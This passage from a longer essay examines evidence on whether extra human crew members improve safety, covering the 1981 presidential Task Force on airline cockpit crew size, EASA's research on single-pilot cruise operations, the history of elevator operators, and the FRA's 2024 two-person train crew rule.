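The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made the safety rules, held hearings on crew size in 1947 after a series of accidents to four-engine airliners. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union, joined the flight engineers in asking for a third crew member. They argued that heavier traffic, complex aircraft, constant radio calls and harder navigation were tiring pilots and making accidents more likely. The airlines' trade association replied that domestic flights no longer needed any of the engineer's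 old duties. Most manufacturers also opposed a third crew member. The exceptions in the industry were Lockheed, which had designed its Constellation for a crew of three, and Eastern and TWA, which had committed to buying it. All three companies stood to gain if their competitors also had to pay for a flight engineer.

The Board ruled in 1948 that every transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds must carry a flight engineer. A weight limit is easy to check, but weight is only a rough guide to the crew's workload. A decade later, the rule guaranteed a third cockpit job on the first American jet airliners, the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8.

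Pilots and flight engineers then fought over who should get that job. In 1961 the National Mediation Board, a federal agency that handles airline and railroad labor disputes, ruled for the pilots at one airline. The decision set off labor actions at other airlines, and the government appointed a presidential commission to sort out the two unions' rights. As with firemen and brakemen, part of the conflict was about which union's members would do the work.

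In April 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had taken over safety regulation, abolished the weight limit for newly certified aircraft. A manufacturer now had to show that its proposed crew could handle the workload. The FAA certified the Douglas DC-9 for two pilots the same year. Douglas had put all the flight controls within reach, and all the indicators within view, of either pilot and simplified other systems.

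Other jets were designed for a crew of three. In the 1970s American airlines always flew the Boeing 707, 720, 727 and 747, the DC-8, the DC-10 and the Lockheed L-1011 with three people in the cockpit. A flight engineer ran critical systems from a separate panel, and if the engineer fell ill, a pilot had to leave the flight controls to set those systems. An airline could not save the engineer's wage without a new cockpit. The engineer was there to operate the aircraft, and any errors they caught were an additional benefit.

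### The third pilot on the Boeing 737

The 737 did not need a third crew member. The FAA certified it for a crew of two in 1967, but the pilots wanted three. According to the Task Force's chronology, the third pilot was the result of labor arbitration, but ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* says Boeing itself required a crew of three, partly because of the union's policy.

After a long evaluation at United Air Lines, federal arbitrators found that two pilots should eventually be enough for the 737, but that a third would contribute to safety while the aircraft was new. In 1970 an arbitration panel required a third crew member on United's 737s for the length of the next union contract. The decision bound only United, but it influenced Western, Wien and Frontier to accept three as well. A year later another arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly with two because its flights in Hawaii had little traffic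 and good weather, but endorsed three for other American 737s.

The arbitrators had based the need for a third pilot on particular conditions, which were a new aircraft, busy skies and bad weather. The aircraft's newness would pass with experience, but by then union contracts provided for the third pilot. Frontier's pilots gave up the position in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two, and a presidential emergency board got them to accept the change in 1979. United and Western still flew their 737s with three pilots in 1981, about 14 years after the aircraft was certified.

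Some airlines flew the 737 with two people in the cockpit and others with three, which allowed an unusually fair comparison, but there were very few events to compare. From 1975 to 1979, the FAA completed enforcement action over five crew-related violations on 737s with two-person crews and three violations on 737s with three-person crews. The Task Force also compared 737 accident rates but did not publish them separately.

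### How the 1981 Task Force came about

In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9, for two pilots. ALPA objected strongly, and Boeing was planning two-person cockpits for its 757 and 767. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) reports that the government set up the Task Force after a deal with the union that averted a walkout on March 2, 1981. Like the railroad boards, the Task Force served to settle a labor dispute as well as to investigate safety.

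President Reagan appointed three members and gave them 120 days. John McLucas, the chairman, was a satellite-company executive who had once run the FAA, whose decision he was now reviewing. Fred Drinkwater headed aircraft operations at a NASA research center, and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf was the Air Force's inspector general. They borrowed experts from NASA and the Air Force, held ten days of public hearings and rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights.

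They unanimously concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They expected the same to hold for the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310, provided these aircraft passed their certification tests.

### Accidents per flight and accidents per hour

McLucas and colleagues compiled a list of 230 accidents involving scheduled American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. They classified 74 as crew-related because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

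| Accidents, 1971–1980 | Crews of two | Crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

On the first line, crews of three had more than twice as many accidents. This was the only difference that the Task Force found statistically significant, but it is very weak evidence about crews. The NTSB counts an accident whenever someone on board suffers a serious injury, even if the aircraft is undamaged. Boeing 747s, which all carried crews of three, accounted for most of the gap, and most of their accidents were injuries in turbulence. Subtracting the accidents that investigators blamed on the crew leaves 1.40 per million departures for crews of two and 4.55 for crews of three, a difference of 3.15 out of the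 total 3.42.

The last line shows the opposite result because three-person crews made longer flights. Dividing the rates per departure by the rates per hour gives an average flight of about 55 minutes for crews of two and about 1 hour 50 minutes for crews of three. Suppose two airlines each have one landing accident per million flights, but one flies one-hour trips and the other two-hour trips. The second has half as many accidents per hour, even though its crews are no better at landing.

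Crew-related accidents mostly happened during takeoff or landing, which every flight does once, so they are better measured per departure. By that measure, two-person crews had a slightly lower rate than three-person crews. Turbulence injuries depend more on time in the air, so they are better measured per flight hour, and the overall hourly rates for the two crew sizes were close.

This evidence doesn't show that the third person was useless. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with crews of two and 51 with crews of three. With so few accidents, the ratio of the two-person crews' accident rate per departure to the three-person crews' rate has an approximate 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.4. A third crew member could have prevented a quarter of these accidents without the effect being detectable in the data.

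The two-person and three-person groups also flew different aircraft on different routes, and each side exploited this. ALPA objected that the three-person group included wide-body jets, which had higher accident rates. In its own comparison, it then added turboprops, which had a worse record than two-person jets, to the two-person group. An FAA study had found a significantly lower accident rate for crews of two. The Task Force reapplied the FAA's own rules for excluding irrelevant accidents and removed 50 more. Crews of two then had a slightly higher accident rate, but the difference was not significant.

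McLucas and colleagues then reviewed the NTSB's files on the 74 crew-related accidents to see whether another person would have helped. No investigator had considered crew size a direct or indirect cause. As with the railroads' missing firemen, the reports could not show what an absent third pilot would have done.

The Task Force concluded that the two safety records were "statistically indistinguishable", and therefore that aircraft with crews of two were "at least as safe". The second claim is stronger than the first, but crews of two had made more than 19 million departures over 14 years. If a crew of two were dangerously small, the accident record would probably have shown it by then.

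### Traffic, altitude and missed warnings

Reports of smaller errors were more favorable to the third crew member. The Task Force studied hazard reports from May 1978 to June 1980 that pilots and controllers had voluntarily submitted to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Among the near collisions that crews of three reported and had noticed in time to take evasive action, the third crew member saw the other aircraft first in 37%.

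Three equally good lookouts would each be first about 33% of the time, so the third person was doing a full share of the looking, even though the engineer's panel often faced sideways, which turned the engineer away from the best view and could block a side window. But the share of first sightings does not show how many collisions the third person prevented, because a pilot might have spotted the same aircraft a second later. It also leaves out every case that all three people noticed too late.

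Actual collisions give some idea of those cases. American jet airliners had 12 relevant mid-air collisions from 1967 to 1979, the last of them between a Boeing 727 and a small Cessna over San Diego in 1978. The Task Force excluded those that the crew could not have avoided. It also excluded a DC-9 collision because a qualified captain was in the spare cockpit seat, so the crew was neither a normal two nor a normal three. That left three collisions with crews of two (0.220 per million departures) and five with crews of three (0.207 per million). In those five, three people failed to avoid an aircraft that they could conceivably have seen in time, and the DC-9 collided despite having an extra captain in the cockpit.

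Evidence from accidents during landing approaches is less favorable to the third crew member. The NTSB had studied 17 of these accidents, 12 of them on aircraft with three-person crews. In only two of the 12 did the third person warn the pilot that the aircraft was off its proper flight path. This sample leaves out most of the third person's successes, because an early warning that the pilot acts on usually prevents an accident, so it can't show how often the third person caught errors. It does show that a trained person with every reason to speak up could sit through a failing approach without warning the pilot.

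Crews of two reported significantly more altitude deviations, in which an aircraft strays from the height assigned by air traffic control, and more problems with distractions. Another person should catch such slips, which are far more common than crashes. McLucas and colleagues nevertheless declined to rely on the reports because nobody had verified them, and crews that filed more may simply have been more willing to report. The forms also did not record crew size, so the Task Force had to infer it, and could do so for only 86 of 149 reports from twin-engine aircraft.

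It also objected that the extra deviations did not lead to more accidents or violations. This objection is weaker because its accident figures were too sparse to reveal a moderate effect. The altitude reports remain the best evidence that a third person caught errors that two people missed, but they do not show how many of those errors would have hurt anyone.

United and ALPA had tried to measure the third pilot's work directly in their 1969 trial on the 737. The third pilot noticed significantly more traffic and more missed procedures than the other two. The Task Force discounted the result because everyone in the cockpit had a stake in it. The pilots knew that a busy third crew member would help preserve the third seat, so the trial showed what that person could do when trying hard, and the other two may have left things for them to find.

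Yet the DC-9-80's certification relied partly on people with a stake in the outcome. Douglas and FAA pilots flew the aircraft on simulated airline schedules, rated their own workload, and unanimously judged the aircraft safe for a crew of two. ALPA read their daily logs and pointed out that the pilots had made numerous errors even though the workload was never high. The Task Force accepted the ratings as part of the best method then available. It rejected the union's proposal to test every new aircraft with both two-person and three-person crews, because it doubted that any practical experiment could separate the effect of crew size from those of training, personality and cockpit design.

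### Did the third person provide real oversight?

The third crew member met some of the four conditions better than others. They had the training and would be in any crash themselves, like a fireman in the cab. But their view was limited, and they depended on a pilot at the controls to act on what they saw. The Task Force reviewed Boeing's worldwide list of accidents and found many in which only the person flying had time to act. In others, the captain already had all the information another crew member could reasonably have offered.

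The unions also valued the third person as a reserve in case a pilot collapsed. The Task Force identified 84 cases in which crew members became incapacitated in flight on American airlines, mostly since the early 1960s, and none had led to a fatal accident. It found examples of both two-person and three-person crews recovering when a member became incapacitated during a landing approach. A common precaution that required only two pilots was the "two-communication" rule, under which one takes over if the other does not respond properly to two spoken messages.

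Manufacturers and airlines argued that a third person could even make a flight less safe. They said a crew with too little to do would become bored and complacent and start chatting. The Task Force found examples supporting both sides, including mishaps that the third crew member seemed to have contributed to, and concluded that neither crew size had a clear advantage in teamwork.

It recommended dealing with each hazard directly, through electronic collision warnings, fewer distractions during critical parts of a flight, and training to recognise a colleague who has quietly become ill. These measures would help a crew of any size. The union's concern about traffic was therefore compatible with dropping the third seat, as long as the government installed the equipment, but ALPA pointed out that the government had failed to carry out earlier recommendations.

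### What the Task Force said about motives

McLucas and colleagues acknowledged that crew size may at times have been a question of jobs, but had "no doubt" that the unions' safety concerns at the time were genuine. They thought it equally wrong to say that supporters of a three-person crew cared only about jobs and that supporters of a two-person crew cared only about profit. They pointed out that pilots would lose their jobs if unnecessary costs ruined the airlines, and that airline executives and their families flew on the same aircraft as everyone else.

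This argument shows that both sides had something to lose from getting the answer wrong, but not that they weighed the risks impartially. A union can win an unnecessary job without bankrupting an airline, and a manufacturer can accept a small extra risk without expecting a crash.

The Task Force's conversations with individual pilots suggest another explanation. Pilots used to flying with three tended to doubt that two were as safe, while those who flew with two tended to think there was no difference. A pilot could honestly believe a third crew member was necessary because they had always relied on one. The pilots' groups did not all agree either. The Allied Pilots Association, which represented American Airlines crews, said the issue was whether two people could do the work as well as a larger crew in their particular cockpit. ALPA itself conceded that a third crew member might one day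 become unnecessary.

ALPA now describes the two-person crew as a concept that was rigorously tested and proven safe, and it is defending the second seat.

### Flying with one pilot

European rules require two pilots at their stations on every commercial jet and on any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. British law still bases the requirement on weight, as the old American rule did. *Single-pilot airline operations* quotes an order that requires two pilots on public transport aircraft above 5,700 kilograms.

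Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which two pilots would take off and land together, but one would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* names Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault as supporters. They argue that the change would ease a pilot shortage and let pilots sleep properly in a rest area instead of napping in the cockpit. Airlines could also fly some long routes with two pilots instead of three or four. A more distant proposal, single-pilot operations, would leave one pilot in charge for the whole flight.

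The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into both ideas. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on earlier studies, industry interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. In the version tested, the resting pilot was away from the controls for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed.

Sleep was a large part of the problem. People can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking, and the test procedure barred a pilot who had just woken from making decisions for the first 15. Many participants found it hard to keep to that rule when something had gone wrong, especially if the captain had been asleep. Some emergencies allow far less time. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully, and in that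 time a resting pilot would have to wake up and put on an oxygen mask.

The pilot left at the controls might also fall ill. In one simulation, a colleague took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a pilot was incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could match a second pilot, who may notice sweating, closing eyes or illogical actions and can ask what is wrong. Even a healthy pilot flying alone would have to stay strapped in for longer than the average interval between toilet breaks, which is a little over two hours.

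In a simulated flight, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. This is a clear example of real oversight, but a single case does not show how often such ordinary errors would occur.

Some results were more encouraging for the manufacturers. One experiment found no effect of recent sleep on how crews performed after an interrupted rest, although few pilots took part. Pilots are already alone at the controls for short periods, when a colleague uses the toilet or takes an approved nap of up to 45 minutes. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some systems meant to support a lone pilot, so the study could not judge how well those systems would work.

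EASA concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, that one pilot in cruise was as safe as two. It now plans to develop "smart cockpit" technology and prove its value on flights with two pilots before considering smaller crews. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) had already reported in January that the agency was moving its decision back from 2027.

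EASA and the 1981 Task Force both faced inconclusive evidence, but they put the burden of proof on opposite sides. In 1981, two-person crews already had a long record, and the Task Force saw no proof that a third person would improve it. Airliners have no comparable record with one pilot, so EASA wants proof that removing the second would do no harm. The second pilot is also harder to replace than the third crew member, whose removal still left someone to check the pilot flying. A lone pilot would have to check their own work.

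Pilots' unions make much the same case. ALPA stresses that two pilots can watch each other for errors and that one can take over immediately if the other collapses. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) warns that commercial pressure can distort certification, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX. Responding to Airbus, an ALPA lawyer said other countries need "better fatigue and rest rules, not fewer pilots" (quoted in Francis, 2025, *RCO Update*).

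The campaign is also openly about jobs. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation calls smaller crews the leading edge of "de-staffing" across aviation and warns, "Today the cockpit. Tomorrow the cabin, the ramp, the tower." Francis reports that 190 members of the US House and 35 senators signed letters backing the two-pilot standard. Neither the jobs argument nor the letters show how safe a lone pilot would be, but the simulator findings don't depend on who cites them.

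The expected savings are uncertain too. Manufacturers hope to use fewer pilots on long flights, but Rutten and colleagues found that most airline costs would stay the same unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours. They saw no sign of such a change.

Another reason for regulators to be cautious about letting one pilot fly alone is that they have to make sure pilots and operators meet the special conditions for doing so. In September 2026, the FAA withdrew an authorization that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*, reports that the agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the previous rules.

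## Elevator operators after automatic elevators

Early passenger elevators needed an operator, who rode in the car, started it with a lever or rope and tried to stop it level with the floor. Inventors began patenting push-button controls in the 1880s, but elevators without operators were still uncommon in 1953. Over those decades engineers built devices for most of the operator's tasks, beginning with the ones that prevented accidents. They had much less success automating the work of watching over and helping passengers.

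### The operator's tasks

Under New York City's *Article 14. Elevators* (1938), operators had to be at least 18, free from serious physical or mental defects, and trained or experienced. The code's 19 instructions for operators included locking the shaft door and closing the car door before starting, preventing crowding, and reporting defects without attempting repairs. If the car stopped suddenly, they had to call the person in charge. If it failed to stop, they had to stay aboard and let the automatic safety devices act. Operators therefore both drove the elevator and oversaw a machine that was already partly automatic.

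| Operator's task | What took it over |
|---|---|
| Stopping level with the floor | Automatic levelling |
| Keeping the car still until the doors were shut | Door interlocks |
| Answering calls in a sensible order | Collective control |
| Preventing overloading | Load sensors |
| Getting help in a breakdown | An alarm bell or telephone, which a passenger has to use |
| Noticing strangers and calming passengers | No direct replacement |

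In Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, the historian Lee Gray traces how the controls developed. Andrew Coyle's 1891 system had a button for each floor and needed only one push. Cyprien Mailloux described his 1894 system as suitable for "unskilled persons", especially in private homes. These early elevators answered one call at a time and could stop level with the floor only at fairly slow speeds. According to Gray, automatic levelling solved the levelling problem in the early 1920s.

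In 1925 engineers at Otis solved the first problem with collective control, in which the car registers several calls and picks up everyone going its way. Elevator World describes one version with an operator, who pressed the buttons and worked the doors, and another without. The version without an operator had a switch under the floor that used a passenger's weight to detect only whether someone was aboard. Later load sensors can keep an overloaded car from leaving.

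### Door interlocks

The worst hazard was the door between the landing and the shaft. Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920* (2019) retells newspaper coverage of a death in Chicago's Reliance Building in 1906. Frank Parkhurst was waiting on the seventh floor, saw the doors half open and stepped through, but the car was a floor below. He fell onto its roof, rolled to the side and died after the car crushed him against the wall. The operator stopped the car as soon as Parkhurst shouted, but an operator cannot see a door on another floor.

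A door interlock at each landing prevents the elevator car from leaving until the shaft door there is closed and locked, and keeps the door locked when the car is elsewhere. In *Results of a Survey of Elevator Interlocks*, Oakes and Dickinson (1921) of the US Bureau of Standards attributed 73.8% of elevator deaths among the public to the lack of such a device. Their figure came from newspaper clippings, but coroners' records from Manhattan showed a similar pattern. Of 721 people killed by elevators there from 1907 to 1918, about 87% fell down the shaft or were caught between the moving car and the doorway. The total includes freight elevators, many of which had no full-time operator, so it does not show how often operators of passenger elevators failed.

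Philadelphia, unlike New York City, required interlocks on passenger elevators. Elevators killed 23 people in Philadelphia in 1918, but only four of them died on passenger elevators, and three of those four were operators or mechanics. Oakes and Dickinson credited the interlocks, and drew a contrast with freight elevators, which weren't required to have them. But freight elevators were more dangerous anyway, because many were open platforms, and Philadelphia's passenger elevators still had operators. The figures are therefore good evidence for adding interlocks to elevators with operators, but they don't show how safe elevators would have been with interlocks alone.

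The interlocks also needed some oversight. About 98% of them worked in buildings with their own elevator maintenance service, but a smaller share worked in busy buildings without one. Each car also needed an emergency switch that bypassed the interlocks, so that passengers could escape a fire or a stalled car. When Oakes and Dickinson checked 504 landings in uptown New York, they found 29.4% unprotected because somebody had left this switch on, although the equipment worked. Another 26% were unprotected because of a breakdown. The engineers recommended a switch that worked only while the operator held it, like a locomotive's dead-man control.

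These results suggest that a person in the car was not a dependable backup for the door device. Many operators had little training, and in busy buildings without regular maintenance they rarely received definite instructions. Yet an attentive operator could catch a hardware fault. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, investigated a later death in which somebody had reconnected a wire to the wrong terminal, bypassing the interlocks and letting the car move with its doors open. An operator who noticed this earlier could have taken the car out of service.

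### Why operators stayed so long

Operatorless elevators became generally accepted in the 1950s, about 60 years after Coyle's design and 25 to 30 years after Otis's collective control. The shorter interval is the better measure of the delay, because the first push-button elevators suited only houses and small apartment buildings. Even that may overstate the delay in large office buildings, where owners rarely used the early version of collective control without an operator. Passengers still had to open and close its doors by hand, and Gray suggests that the power doors of the time may have seemed unsafe with no operator present.

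Once automatic elevators suited their buildings, owners could save on wages by switching. Gray cites a 1927 estimate by an Otis representative that two elevators running around the clock needed four operators, at about $4,000 a year in total. Otis sold automatic elevators, so it had an interest in making the saving look large. Some owners chose "dual control", with an operator at rush hours and push buttons the rest of the day.

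Passengers were also wary. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a 1954 *New Yorker* article about an automatic elevator in Manhattan that played recorded instructions. According to the article, most elevators in big new buildings were designed to be automatic, but operators would run them until owners were convinced that tenants were brave enough to press the buttons. The operators were there partly to reassure people, so owners had a reason to keep them even without union pressure.

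Manufacturers tried to provide that reassurance with recordings. Westinghouse called its recordings the "Phantom Voice", and Otis introduced a rival, "Elevoice", in 1955. The messages asked passengers to press a button or release the door, and one told them to be calm because a protective device was operating. If the car broke down, a passenger could ring an alarm bell or, in some cars, speak to an engineer. The recordings couldn't detect whether a passenger was panicking or ill.

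Existing equipment also slowed the change. A building with manual elevators needed operators until its owner replaced the controls, and according to Elevator World, the industry in 1953 was trying to get the most out of such systems while learning about the new ones. A few manual elevators are still running. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* reports that one from 1926 in Minneapolis has an operator three days a week, and that riders enjoy the conversation. Some owners presumably kept operators for service or prestige. Otis designed one department store system to give the operator time to announce what was on sale at each floor. There is little evidence of how much prestige mattered compared with the cost of new equipment.

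### The 1945 strike

Because office elevators could not run without operators, a strike could close a tall building even if everyone else came to work. New York operators struck in 1934, in 1936, and again for six days in September 1945. In the 1945 strike, about 1.5 million New Yorkers would not cross picket lines or climb the stairs, according to *Our History* by 32BJ SEIU, the union that now represents building workers in the city. *Commercial Life Paralysed* (1945), in New Zealand's Timaru Herald, estimated that 250,000 clothing workers were idle. On the fifth day, the War Labor Board persuaded both sides to accept arbitration, and Mayor Fiorello La Guardia appealed to the operators to return to work, according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945).

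This strike probably did not cause a sudden switch to automatic elevators, though popular histories often treat it as the turning point. Gizmodo, for example, writes that "everything changed" in 1945 and puts the city's lost taxes at $100 million. But operatorless elevators were still uncommon eight years later, and the public was still wary of them in 1954. The strike did give owners a reason besides wages to automate, since an operators' strike wouldn't stop automatic elevators. Owners may have needed years to order and install new equipment, so the delay doesn't rule out an effect.

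Automation was also not the main issue in the strike. Parziale (2021) studied it together with a dock strike and presents both as displays of solidarity, in which workers respected one another's picket lines and struck in sympathy. According to 32BJ, the settlement included ten years of labor peace and an anti-discrimination policy. Labor peace alone does not require an operator in an automatic car, though a ten-year agreement could have slowed the removal of operators if it had protected their jobs.

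### The case for operators in automatic cars

In 1953, the Elevator Operators Union in Chicago began a campaign against automatic elevators, fearing that many of its members would lose their jobs. Manufacturers said the city led the nation in fully automatic elevators for office buildings. Pessimists Archive's *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators* (1953) reproduces a newspaper report on the campaign. The union's local president, Martin Dwyer, represented 4,000 operators and starters (the people who dispatched the cars). He told tenants that their rent would not fall, and that operators could have prevented assaults, robberies and even murders in apartment houses. He added that operators had certain police powers and carried badges.

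Dwyer's argument was mainly about crime, which the new elevators did less to prevent than falls. It was plausible for crimes inside the car, since an operator would see the attacker and could call for help. But Dwyer also mentioned crimes in vestibules, which an operator can't see from the tenth floor and a doorman could watch all day.

It is unclear whether any American city or state ever required an operator in a fully automatic elevator. New York's 1938 code recognised self-service elevators, which passengers ran themselves. A local ordinance on eCode360 requires a competent operator in every passenger elevator but exempts "full automatic push-button elevators". Such a rule protects the operator's job only while the elevator needs a driver. The federal rule on flight engineers, by contrast, was based on an aircraft's weight, regardless of whether two pilots could fly it without an engineer.

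New York later addressed some of the crime risk with equipment. The New York State Senate's *Mirrors in connection with self-service elevators* sets out a law requiring a mirror in every self-service elevator in an apartment building, placed so that people can see whether anyone is inside before entering. The mirror helps passengers notice a stranger, but they have to decide what to do. Another section of the same law covers tenants' rights to run a lobby attendant service, which puts a person back on watch in the lobby instead of the elevator.

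No known published figures compare accidents or crime in attended and unattended cars. No national agency collected elevator accident statistics between 1870 and 1920, according to Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920 Statistics*, and the local records are fragmentary. The record therefore doesn't show whether removing operators made passengers less safe, or whether Dwyer was right about robberies.

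A simple comparison of attended and automatic elevators would also mislead. If an old attended car lacked the interlock that a new automatic car had, the automatic car's lower accident rate might reflect the interlock rather than the operator's absence. Crime figures would have a similar problem if owners kept operators in wealthier buildings. A fair test would compare accidents and crimes per trip in similar cars and buildings, with and without an operator.

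### The only occupation that automation eliminated

The economist James Bessen examined what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. His 2016 working paper attributed only one disappearance largely to automation, that of the elevator operator, according to Time's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*. Others disappeared for different reasons. For example, people stopped wanting the services of boardinghouse keepers, and the technology telegraph operators used became obsolete, according to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017).

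Bessen's finding shows that machines rarely take over everything in an occupation. The finding is compatible with automation often putting people out of work, because an occupation that lost 90% of its workers would still count as surviving. Even some of the elevator operators' work was left for people to do, as receptionists and security guards took over tasks such as greeting visitors and guiding them to the right office (ECN 2019).

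### Attendants in the New York subway

New York's subway has kept attendants in the automatic elevators at five stations in upper Manhattan, where the platforms are so deep that riders depend on elevators. One station is 180 feet below the street. In 2018 the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, planned to reassign all 26 attendants. *Subway station elevator attendants in Upper Manhattan may get reassigned* (NY1, 2018) described the change as part of a round of cost-cutting. The MTA expected to save $11 million over five years, or about $85,000 a year per attendant. It dropped the plan after the Transport Workers Union objected (NY1, 2018).

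The union argued mostly that attendants watched over riders and helped them. In *Union*, a statement from TWU Local 100, an official said that attendants made riders feel secure and could alert the police and stop people from panicking. Jobs also mattered, because the attendants were on "restricted duty" and many had physical disabilities, which could make other transit work harder for them.

The MTA tried again in 2023. Elevator World's *NYC MTA Plans To Reassign Elevator Operators at Deep Manhattan Stations* (2023) reports that the agency wanted to move the attendants to cleaning work because new elevators had better security and communications systems. The union sued. According to Elevator World's *Judge Keeps NY Elevator Operators in Place With Order*, a judge kept the attendants in place, holding that removing them amounted to closing a means of access to the stations, and scheduled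 hearings on whether their removal would unlawfully deny a service to disabled riders. The judge therefore kept them to preserve access, not because of any finding that they prevented accidents or crimes.

These stations would be a good place to measure what an attendant adds, because each has at least one staffed elevator beside unstaffed ones. The MTA could compare how often passengers report crimes, injuries or breakdowns in staffed and unstaffed elevators, and how quickly help arrives. It would need to account for differences in who rides each type, since a union representative said that many riders wait for the elevator with an attendant.

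## The second person on today's trains

American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). On a freight train the two are usually an engineer, who drives, and a conductor. Railroads justified removing firemen by pointing out that two people would remain in the cab, and they now want more freedom to run trains with one. The old inquiries into firemen can't settle whether one person is enough, because they were mostly about the need for a third lookout.

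Defenders of the second crew member tend not to distinguish between three benefits: preventing accidents, helping after them, and looking after passengers. The evidence for each is quite different.

### What the conductor does

The engineer does nearly everything that moves or stops the train. The conductor leads the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with anything unusual, such as a mechanical fault. Much of the conductor's work is on the ground. It includes throwing switches, coupling cars and air hoses, setting hand brakes and replacing failed parts, according to a 2018 letter to the US Department of Transportation from a Minnesota officer of SMART-TD, a union with members on all the largest railroads.

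The conductor also checks the engineer in the cab, and an automatic braking system called positive train control now does some of this checking. It is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from speeding, entry into work zones, and movement through a switch left in the wrong position. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, identified eight of the conductor's safety functions that the system does not perform. The system is not designed to prevent a train from hitting a child on the track, for instance.

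The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) puts the system's coverage at about 42% of the US rail network. On those lines the conductor is a third check against a missed signal, after the engineer and the computer, and probably adds little unless the system is out of order, which does happen. On the other 58% the conductor is the second check. These percentages are shares of the network and don't show how many trains run on each kind of line.

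A conductor riding in the cab meets the four conditions for real oversight fairly well. They can see the track ahead, are trained to judge danger, can apply the emergency brake, and would be in any crash themselves.

### The 2024 rule

The FRA issued its crew-size rule in April 2024, and it took effect that June. The rule requires at least two crew members on every train unless an exception applies. The main exceptions depend on the railroad's size and on whether the train carries the most dangerous cargoes, such as 20 or more loaded tank cars of certain hazardous materials.

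| Type of service | Can one person run the train? |
|---|---|
| Freight on the largest railroads (Class I) | Only with FRA approval |
| Smaller freight railroad, one-person service at least two years old when the rule took effect | Yes, after notifying the FRA, even with the most dangerous cargoes |
| Smaller freight railroad, new one-person service without those cargoes | Yes, after notifying the FRA |
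| Smaller freight railroad, new one-person service with those cargoes | Only with FRA approval |
| Passenger service that already used one-person crews | Yes, with an approved emergency plan |

A railroad that needs approval must submit a risk assessment and show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. The public then has 60 days to comment, and the FRA normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition. A railroad that wins approval must report on the safety of the service every year.

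A smaller railroad that only has to notify the FRA must still plan for derailments, chemical releases, blocked road crossings and the collapse of a train's lone crew member. It also needs a working radio and an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm when the engineer has not touched the controls for a while and stops the train if nobody responds. Federal standards allow an interval of 110 to 130 seconds at speeds below 20 miles an hour. At 15 miles an hour, a train covers about half a mile in that time. A conductor might notice a collapsed engineer sooner, though perhaps not by much, judging by the European cockpit simulation.

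The FRA's rule guarantees a second person on the train, but it is weaker on where that person has to be. *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), in the online federal code (eCFR), lets a crew member who isn't driving ride anywhere on the moving train, as long as they can do their duties and talk directly to the engineer. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee a second lookout. A conductor in a trailing locomotive can't see a signal ahead and so fails the first of the four conditions, though they could still help after a derailment.

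### Preventing accidents

When the FRA first proposed a two-person rule in 2016, it admitted it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, partly for that reason. In 2024 it still lacked the data to estimate the rule's benefits in dollars. Its most specific example of an accident was a train that keeps running after its lone engineer becomes unresponsive, in a locomotive with no device to stop it. The agency said the rule could make such an accident less likely even if none had happened yet.

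The FRA did have figures showing that accidents caused by human factors rose 41%, from 0.95 per million train miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. But Vantuono points out in *FRA Crew Size Rule* that none of the largest railroads runs one-person trains, because their labor agreements prevent it. Most of the accidents behind the increase therefore probably happened on trains with two people on board, so the figures can't show that one-person crews have more accidents. At most they suggest that the job is getting harder, perhaps because some freight trains are now nearly three miles long, and that this is a bad time to remove a crew member. That was roughly the FRA's argument, and it is a reasonable case for caution, but it doesn't measure how many accidents conductors prevent.

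The railroads' evidence has the opposite weakness. Ron Batory, who ran the FRA in 2019, relied on a study that the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the large railroads' trade group, had commissioned from the consulting firm Oliver Wyman. It found no concrete evidence that trains with two-person crews were safer. With few one-person trains and few serious accidents, a study could easily miss a real difference.

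The rule should improve the data, because smaller railroads with established one-person services had to submit up to five years of accident records. But these railroads will be difficult to compare with large ones. The FRA describes their operations as generally less complex, so a good record for one person on a short line would be little evidence of how safely one person could run a three-mile train.

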